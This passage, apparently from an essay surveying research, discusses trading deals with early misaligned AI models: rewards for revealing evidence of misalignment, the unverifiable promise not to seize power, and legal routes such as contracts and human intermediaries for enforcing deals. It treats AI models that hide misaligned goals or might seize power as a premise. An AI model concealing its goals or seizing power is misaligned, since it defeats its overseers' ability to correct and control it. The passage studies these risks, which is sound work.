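*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires even less of the model. It only has to behave better when someone offers it a deal and be sensitive to whether they follow through. Ants fail this test because they will follow a trail of honey even if you took the honey away last time. Current models might pass it for simple deals, even if they act on different goals in different contexts. The post compares the simplest deals to prompt engineering with a reward that people actually deliver. Such deals are closer to incentives than to agreements in Gilbert's sense, but they fit Massin and Tieffenbach's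 view that one accepts an offer by doing what the offerer asks.

How much a deal relies on the model's word depends on what the developers want in return. A single copy of the model can hand over evidence of its misalignment in one conversation, and the developers can check it at once. Developers would most like to be able to trust a promise not to seize power, but they have the least reason to, because it would have to bind nearly every copy in every high-stakes situation for a long time, and nobody could verify it until much later. The post therefore discounts the value of that promise by the model's credibility.

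The model has reason to be suspicious too, because its developers can delete its memories, feed it false documents and invent a deal to see what it does. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes models as in a very vulnerable epistemic position for this reason, and looks for ways people could make believable promises to them. The taxonomy post favours rewards that developers can deliver quickly and can't take back, since a model that already has its reward doesn't have to trust anyone to honour the deal later.

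Others look to the law to hold people to their side of an agreement. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers giving AI systems a form of legal personhood, like a company's, which would let them own property, sign contracts and have legal duties. It notes that offering money to a model such as Claude may already help with safety, but only if people can follow through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts as a main way of governing AI agents, because courts have thoroughly tested contract law on people. But contracts work on people in large part because people can lose money in court, and an agent with no property can't. Its contract would have to be enforced through its software or the company that runs it.

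*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a scheme that avoids giving the model any legal standing. A human intermediary signs an enforceable contract in which another person or company promises a benefit if the model meets agreed criteria. The model doesn't have to promise anything or be able to owe anything. A company that signed such a contract without intending to provide the benefit would be in much the same position as Tom, except that the intermediary could sue it.
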